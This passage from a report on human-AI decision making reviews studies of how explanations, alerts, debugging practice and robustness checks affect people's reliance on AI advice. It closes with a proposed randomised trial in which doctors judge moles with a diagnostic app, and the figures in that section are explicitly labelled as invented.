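Nobody evaluated the classifier without the tool, so the answer to the second question lacks a comparison. Assurers who scrolled through the same pictures in an ordinary folder might have found the same faults. NHS England also didn't test whether the assurers could predict the classifier's next mistakes. Some assurers confused the tool with the classifier, and one wanted the tool to have an "other" class, which only the classifier could provide. None of them mentioned the hybrid animals, which the team had generated hoping they would lie near the decision boundary.

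For the fourth question, the volunteers' majority labels were 49 cats, 38 dogs and 61 wild animals when they saw the prediction, and 49, 36 and 63 when they didn't. Although these totals are similar, the majority label changed for nine images, not counting five with tied votes. The volunteers disagreed about all nine, and with seven votes per image in each condition, a majority can easily change by chance.

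### Practice in finding an AI's mistakes

*To Err Is AI! Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) tested whether people rely on an AI more appropriately after they have practised finding its faults. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, in two batches of ten. For each review, they gave an initial judgement, saw the AI's advice with ten highlighted words as an explanation, and then gave a final judgement. The AI was right on eight reviews in each batch.

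Between the batches, 177 participants in three groups practised on eight more reviews. They corrected the highlighting where it seemed wrong, said whether they thought the advice was correct, and received feedback. A control group of 57 judged the same eight reviews without feedback. The table gives the averages for the groups that practised.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of final judgements | 67% | 63% |
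| Final agreement with the AI | 68% | 66% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 34% | 28% |
| Relative AI reliance | 38% | 30% |
| Relative self-reliance | 64% | 61% |

Participants relied on the AI less but did not get better at choosing when to rely on it. Always following it would have given them 80% accuracy. Reliance fell most clearly in the group that began its practice with wrong advice and unhelpful highlighting, where relative AI reliance dropped from 43% to 29%.

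He and colleagues suspect that seeing the AI's weaknesses early put people off. The practice reviews also exaggerated those weaknesses, because the AI's advice was wrong on half of them but on only a fifth of the others. Even before practising, participants underestimated the AI, guessing on average that it had been right on about six reviews in ten.

The practice did not help, but it may not have caused the fall. Sessions lasted 51 minutes on average, so people may have grown tired. He and colleagues also found no significant difference when they compared the changes in all four groups, including the control group.

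These participants corrected highlighted words but never altered a review to see whether the advice would change, so the study applies to robustness checks only by analogy. A clinician who has just watched the app fail on edited photos may also underestimate it, especially if she chose the edits to make it fail.

### What other aids have achieved

Some aids do help people tell right advice from wrong. In another of Cohen and colleagues' studies, 80 people answered logic questions from a law-school admission test with advice from an AI that was right on six out of ten. The table compares two of the four groups of 20.

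| | AI's answer alone | With a written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI answers followed | 62.5% | 89.2% |
| Wrong AI answers corrected | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Final accuracy | 48.5% | 72.5% |

The explanation helped the group respond better to both the AI's right and wrong answers. The group scored higher than the AI's 60% but still missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

Explanations didn't have this effect on visual puzzles. In a study of 100 people, participants who saw a written explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw the AI's probabilities, though the differences between groups were not statistically significant. A likely reason is that descriptions of visual patterns are harder to verify than verbal arguments, which a reader can check step by step against the question. If so, a robustness check should work best when users can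 see for themselves that the altered input is valid and what the decision should be.

Showing similar cases has had less success. In Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, 69 physicians diagnosed chest X-rays, sometimes with four confirmed examples of the diagnosis the AI proposed. When the AI was right, their accuracy was 69% with the examples and 64% with the AI's diagnosis alone, a difference well within the margin of error. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 27% either way. They got only 24% of those cases right without any AI, so the 27% probably reflects hard cases more than over-reliance. In the experiment by Casolin and colleagues, the 274 participants relied more on wrong advice when explanations included examples, even though such explanations seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret.

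An alert about an unusual input resembles a failed robustness check, since both warn the user about a single decision. In *Exploring How Anomalous Model Input and Output Alerts Affect Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Radensky, Burson and colleagues (2022) showed such alerts to four radiologists and four other physicians, using a mock-up of a program that looks for pneumonia. The alert appeared on X-rays that looked like children's, which a model trained on adults may misread. All four non-radiologists wanted the alert, but only one radiologist did. Four of the eight physicians said it led them to disregard the AI.

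Radensky and colleagues did not measure whether this alert made anyone more accurate. Their follow-up study, with 33 radiologists, tested only alerts about very high or low confidence and found no improvement. The radiologists had little room to improve, because they were right on about seven of the eight relevant X-rays before they saw the AI's suggestion. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that simply showing the AI's confidence helped people follow correct suggestions and reject wrong ones. Showing the AI's past performance probably made them rely on it more even when it was wrong.

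### Evidence to act on, or a misleading impression

The argument for giving users these checks is that they provide evidence about the user's own decision, which a general accuracy figure does not. The admissions experiment showed that people can learn from altering inputs, and the assurers found real faults in a classifier that had seemed nearly perfect. Results on the logic questions suggest that people can also act well on evidence they can verify.

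Such checks could make users' judgments worse, because people may give a single result too much weight. A clinician might reverse every AI answer that fails the check, even though such answers were still right slightly more often than wrong in the invented example of 1,000 decisions. She might also examine the mole less carefully when the answer passes.

The evidence favors the second view when users explore freely. In a study by Liu and colleagues that used altered inputs and decisions with known answers, participants liked the feature but didn't become more accurate. A hospital shouldn't expect better diagnoses just from giving its staff a tool for editing inputs.

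These experiments did not test planned checks, in which users write down the results they expect beforehand and are told how often a decision that passes or fails turns out to be right. Both steps address the mistakes that free exploration encourages, but they may not improve users' judgments. In Raees and Papangelis's review, seven studies reported that an aid made reliance more appropriate, five reported a negative effect and six no clear effect.

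### A trial that could decide

The trial should recruit the people who will run the checks. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices. General practitioners could judge moles with known biopsy results, using several real photos of each mole taken under different lamps. A dermatologist who hasn't seen the app's answers would confirm that the photos are valid.

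Each doctor would judge 20 moles, on four of which the app is wrong. For every mole, she gives an initial judgement, sees the app's answer and score, and has three more minutes before her final judgement. The trial assigns doctors at random to one of three groups:

- The control group spends the three minutes re-examining the original photo.
- The second group writes down an expected result, submits the other photos and sees the new answers.
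- The third group does the same and also sees how often decisions that passed or failed were right on earlier cases.

Equal time matters because looking at a mole for longer might help by itself. The third group would show whether people need guidance to interpret the results.

The main outcome should be the share of correct advice that doctors follow minus the share of wrong advice they follow. The figures below are invented.

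| Possible result | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Difference | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 74% |
| Check makes doctors distrust the app | 70% | 40% | 30 points | 68% |
| Check helps doctors spot its mistakes | 78% | 35% | 43 points | 75.4% |

In the second row, doctors follow wrong advice less often, but only because they follow all advice less often. In the third row, they are much better at telling right advice from wrong, yet accuracy rises by only 1.4 points because the app is seldom wrong. The trial should also count missed melanomas and unnecessary referrals separately, since a missed melanoma does far more harm.

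The trial needs about 167 judgements of wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 35% in how often doctors follow that advice. If each doctor judges four pieces of wrong advice, that means at least 42 doctors per group, and in practice more, because one doctor's judgements tend to resemble each other. The researchers could also ask about trust without affecting the result much. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people who had to report their trust were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% for those who did not.

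Some of the app's wrong answers will pass the check, and some of its correct ones will fail. The researchers should compare how the two groups handle those moles. The check has misled the doctors who ran it if they accept more of these wrong answers, or reject more of these correct ones, than the control group does. The researchers can then weigh both kinds of harm against the mistakes that the check helped doctors catch.
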